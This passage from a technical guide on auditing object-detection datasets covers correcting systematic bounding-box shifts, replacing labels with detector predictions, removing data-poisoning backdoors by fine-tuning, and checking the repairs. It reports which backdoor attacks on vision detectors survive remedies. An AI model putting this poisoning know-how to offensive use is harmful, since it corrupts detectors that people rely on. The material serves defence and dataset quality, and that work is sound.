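A shift is easiest to repair when a software fault applied it equally to every box. If a script counted pixels from 1 instead of 0, the auditor subtracts 1 from every coordinate. This correction may be wrong for boxes that another program has since trimmed to fit the image, because their right or bottom edge may already be correct. Rerunning the conversion from the original file avoids this problem.

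When a shift is caused by habit, the auditor has to estimate it from redrawn boxes. With 71 boxes and a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the estimate has a standard error of 0.36 pixels, so subtracting it from the labels will usually leave a small shift. The subtraction also leaves all the random error in the labels.

Some shifts need a different correction for each box. Timing errors in LiDAR labels grow with an object's speed, so Justo Miro and colleagues estimated each object's motion and moved its boxes accordingly. As an alternative, they mention leaving each box where it fits the sensor data and recording the exact time when that position was right. They think this could be more accurate, but it would break the convention of giving all boxes in a scan the same time. They left correcting whole datasets and retraining detectors on them to future work.

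Subtraction doesn't work if only some of the boxes in a group are wrong. In the main ShrinkBox experiment, 4% of the eligible car boxes were too small. If those were 15% too short on average, the group as a whole would average 0.6% too short. Making every box 0.6% taller would leave the altered ones more than 14% too short and make the correct ones slightly too tall.

Redrawing the affected group gives each box its own correction, but it often changes more than the auditor intended. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a correction of 97 KITTI images that removed 41 of the 566 original boxes, modified 494 and added 430. The paper attributes the modifications to systematic inaccuracies in the original tight boxes, but the number of modified boxes doesn't establish that the errors shared a direction.

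If the people who redraw the boxes in one group leave slightly more room around objects than the original annotators did, the repair creates a new conditional shift. The auditor should therefore have the same people redraw some boxes outside the group and compare them with the originals.

Dropping the affected labels is the quickest correction. The auditor has to drop the whole image or mark the object as a region to ignore, as KITTI does with its "don't care" areas, rather than leave the object unlabelled. Dropping labels works well for a few hundred shrunken car boxes among thousands of correct ones, but badly for the umbrella backdoor. Although removing the backdoor's 1,779 images would shrink COCO's training set by only 1.5%, the detector would have no correctly labelled example of a person under an umbrella in that position.

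### Replacing labels with a detector's predictions

A detector can redraw the boxes for a whole dataset in hours, which makes its predictions an attractive replacement for doubtful labels. In an early example, *Bounding-box deep calibration for high performance face detection*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the face detector TinaFace on the training images of WIDER FACE, a large public dataset. When a prediction had above-average confidence and its IoU with the label was between 0.5 and 0.8, they replaced the label with the prediction. This changed 22,981 boxes in 36 seconds.

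Retraining TinaFace on the new labels raised its AP from 95.9 to 96.3 on easy faces and from 92.6 to 92.8 on hard ones. Small detectors gained more, up to 2.5 points on hard faces. But replacing more labels isn't always better, even when the detector is good. When the researchers replaced labels over the whole IoU range from 0.5 to 1, TinaFace's AP on hard faces fell to 92.4, slightly below the original.

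They justified the replacement partly by the lower training loss. But the loss measures the distance between label and prediction, so replacing a label with a prediction lowers it whether or not the new box fits the face better. They also compared the boxes by eye and found that some labels were plainly wrong, but in other cases both boxes looked reasonable.

The main danger is that the detector has already learned the shift. In the terms of the edge model, a label is at $t+s+\varepsilon$. If the detector has learned a share $\lambda$ of the shift, its prediction is at $t+\lambda s+e$. Replacing the label changes its error from

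$$s+\varepsilon\quad\text{to}\quad\lambda s+e$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the whole shift the detector learned goes back into the data. In the earlier example, half of 500 taxis had boxes 6 pixels too narrow, and the detector learned to draw every taxi's box 3 pixels too narrow. Replacing all the labels with the detector's boxes leaves the average error at 3 pixels but makes all 500 labels wrong instead of 250. The labels then agree closely with the detector, so ranking them by disagreement no longer finds the errors.

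A detector trained on other data avoids copying the shift, but the IoU limits still determine which labels are replaced. A label that is 5% too tight on every side has an IoU of 0.81 with the correct box, so this method would not replace it. Under the ShrinkBox rule, even a perfect detector would replace only the altered boxes on cars between about 12 and 42 metres away.

More recent studies report larger gains, mostly from correcting other kinds of error. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), Yu, Xuan and colleagues planted errors in 10% of the training labels of four weed datasets and left the validation labels unchanged. On one dataset, mAP at the 0.50 threshold was 60.7 with the faulty labels, 65.8 after automatic correction and 69.6 with human-verified labels. The other three datasets gave similar results. A second table in the paper lists the mAP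 scores for human-verified labels as the automatic method's scores, so the advertised gain of 5% to 25% is unreliable.

Their program also deletes any label where the detector finds no object. This is risky after an attack that deletes boxes. If the attacker left the labels on a few people under umbrellas, but the detector has learned to ignore such people, the program would delete those correct labels too.

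Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, relabelled COCO without manual work. Detectors trained on the new labels did better than those trained on the originals, especially when the validation labels were high quality. The new version has over 200,000 more boxes on small objects, which could explain much of the improvement even if the boxes fit no better.

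Human review helps only if reviewers judge the edges of the boxes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, reviewers decide whether a detector's box contains a pedestrian, not whether the box fits. Collecting eleven answers to this question takes 38 seconds per box in total, while drawing a box takes 44 seconds. According to the study, poor-quality review can also introduce more errors than it corrects.

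### The model already trained

Correcting the labels doesn't change a detector already trained on the wrong ones. If the detector has learned a known overall shift, an engineer can subtract the shift from its output as a temporary fix. Fine-tuning (further training) on correct labels should also help, because every correctly labelled object trains the detector away from the error. A backdoor is harder to remove this way because images without the trigger don't train the detector to ignore it.

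Chan and colleagues tested this by training detectors on poisoned COCO data and fine-tuning them on clean Pascal VOC data. They conclude that fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor, but their results support this for only two of the four attacks. The table lists attack success rates for Faster R-CNN first, then YOLOv3. The test images also changed from COCO to Pascal VOC, so small differences in these rates are weak evidence of fine-tuning's effect.

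| Effect of the trigger | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False person appears | 95.4% / 95.8% | 93.8% / 92.1% |
| Person disappears | 80.0% / 57.4% | 63.0% / 50.9% |
| One object becomes a person | 62.8% / 59.4% | 18.1% / 17.6% |
| Every object becomes a person | 47.4% / 48.5% | 13.9% / 14.5% |

Chan and colleagues suggest that the two renaming attacks weakened because some classes differ between the datasets. Pascal VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors, for example, while COCO's has only televisions. After fine-tuning, the trigger turned 38% of cars into people but only 5% of televisions. An auditor who fine-tunes on data with the same class definitions as the poisoned set might therefore remove less of the backdoor.

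In January 2026, *BadDet+* reported tests with much less clean data. The researchers fine-tuned traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, using ten random selections of each size. Their disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. That attack alters the training loss as well as the data, but Chan and colleagues' renaming attack, which alters only the data, also remained a serious threat in nearly every test. After fine-tuning, Chan and colleagues' attack generally outperformed the renaming version of *BadDet+*. These results don't rule out that fine-tuning could work with a large clean dataset.

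*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, stronger remedy from the same group. The method alters the pixels of one object in each clean image until the detector misclassifies or misses it, then trains the detector to recognise the object anyway. The group used 500 clean images from Pascal VOC or 100 from a traffic-sign dataset. With the best of the older methods, which included ordinary fine-tuning and pruning, the median attack success rate was still 94.5% on Pascal VOC and 65.3% on traffic signs. The new method reduced it to 16.3% and 3.7%, though the detectors kept up to 10 percentage points less of their original mAP.

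Disappearance attacks were harder to remove, with median success rates of 38% and 25% after the repair. The method doesn't cover triggers that create false objects, the kind that best survived Chan and colleagues' fine-tuning. It also searches only for changes to class scores, so it probably wouldn't find a trigger that only shrinks boxes.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on a backdoor that changes box size. It is safer to retrain on the corrected labels, starting from weights that were never trained on the suspect ones. This takes more computation, and it works only if nearly all the false labels have been corrected. Correcting three-quarters of the 592 altered boxes in the ShrinkBox experiment, for example, would leave 148. That is 1% of the eligible boxes, which was enough for the attack to work on some models.

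### Checking the repair

The auditor needs a fresh blind sample to check the correction, because the sample used to estimate the annotation shift can't show whether that estimate was wrong. Subtracting the average error of 100 boxes from those same boxes always brings their average error to zero, even if the estimate is inaccurate for the dataset as a whole. The auditor should run the same group tests on the new sample, with an extra column recording whether the correction changed each box.

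Each kind of error needs its own check. When Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated KITTI, the estimated share of objects without a box fell from 41.5% to 11.6%. But the estimated rate of wrong class names didn't fall in any of their four datasets. In Pascal VOC it rose from 1.4% to 3.0%, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

Checking a dataset after correcting a backdoor requires a large sample. If an auditor finds no altered boxes among 300 eligible ones, up to about 1% of the eligible boxes could still be altered, a ratio at which ShrinkBox often worked. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 boxes, even if the auditor recognises every altered box.

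The test labels need the same correction as the training labels, or a better detector may score worse. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier effort to re-annotate COCO that tended to lower mAP. It helps to score the old and new detectors on both the original and corrected test labels. After a shift is repaired, the new detector should score higher on the corrected labels, even if it scores lower on the original ones.

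AP can miss a small remaining shift, so the auditor should also compare signed box size and downstream error before and after the repair. Suppose a supplier labelled 4,000 cars and 1,000 vans in night images. The car boxes are 10% too short and the van boxes are correct, but the auditor treats all the vehicles as one group. The average height error is −8%, so the auditor divides every height by 0.92, which makes every box 8.7% taller.

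The table shows the result, assuming a detector learns exactly the sizes in its labels. Another program then calculates distance from box height, using a formula fitted to each class's correct boxes.

| Labels | Car height error | Van height error | Average height error | Car at 40 m appears at | Van at 40 m appears at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10% | 0% | −8% | 44.4 m | 40 m |
| All boxes 8.7% taller | −2.2% | +8.7% | 0% | 40.9 m | 36.8 m |
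| Only car boxes corrected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40 m | 40 m |

After the first repair, the average height error is zero and the average distance error is only 0.07 metres, yet every van appears more than 3 metres too close. The auditor could find the mistake by checking cars and vans separately in a fresh sample of 80 cars and 20 vans. If individual boxes vary by 6%, the standard error is 0.7% for the cars and 1.3% for the vans, so the remaining height error in each class is more than three standard errors from zero. The auditor would then restore the van boxes from the saved copy, divide the original car heights by 0.90, and draw another sample before retraining.
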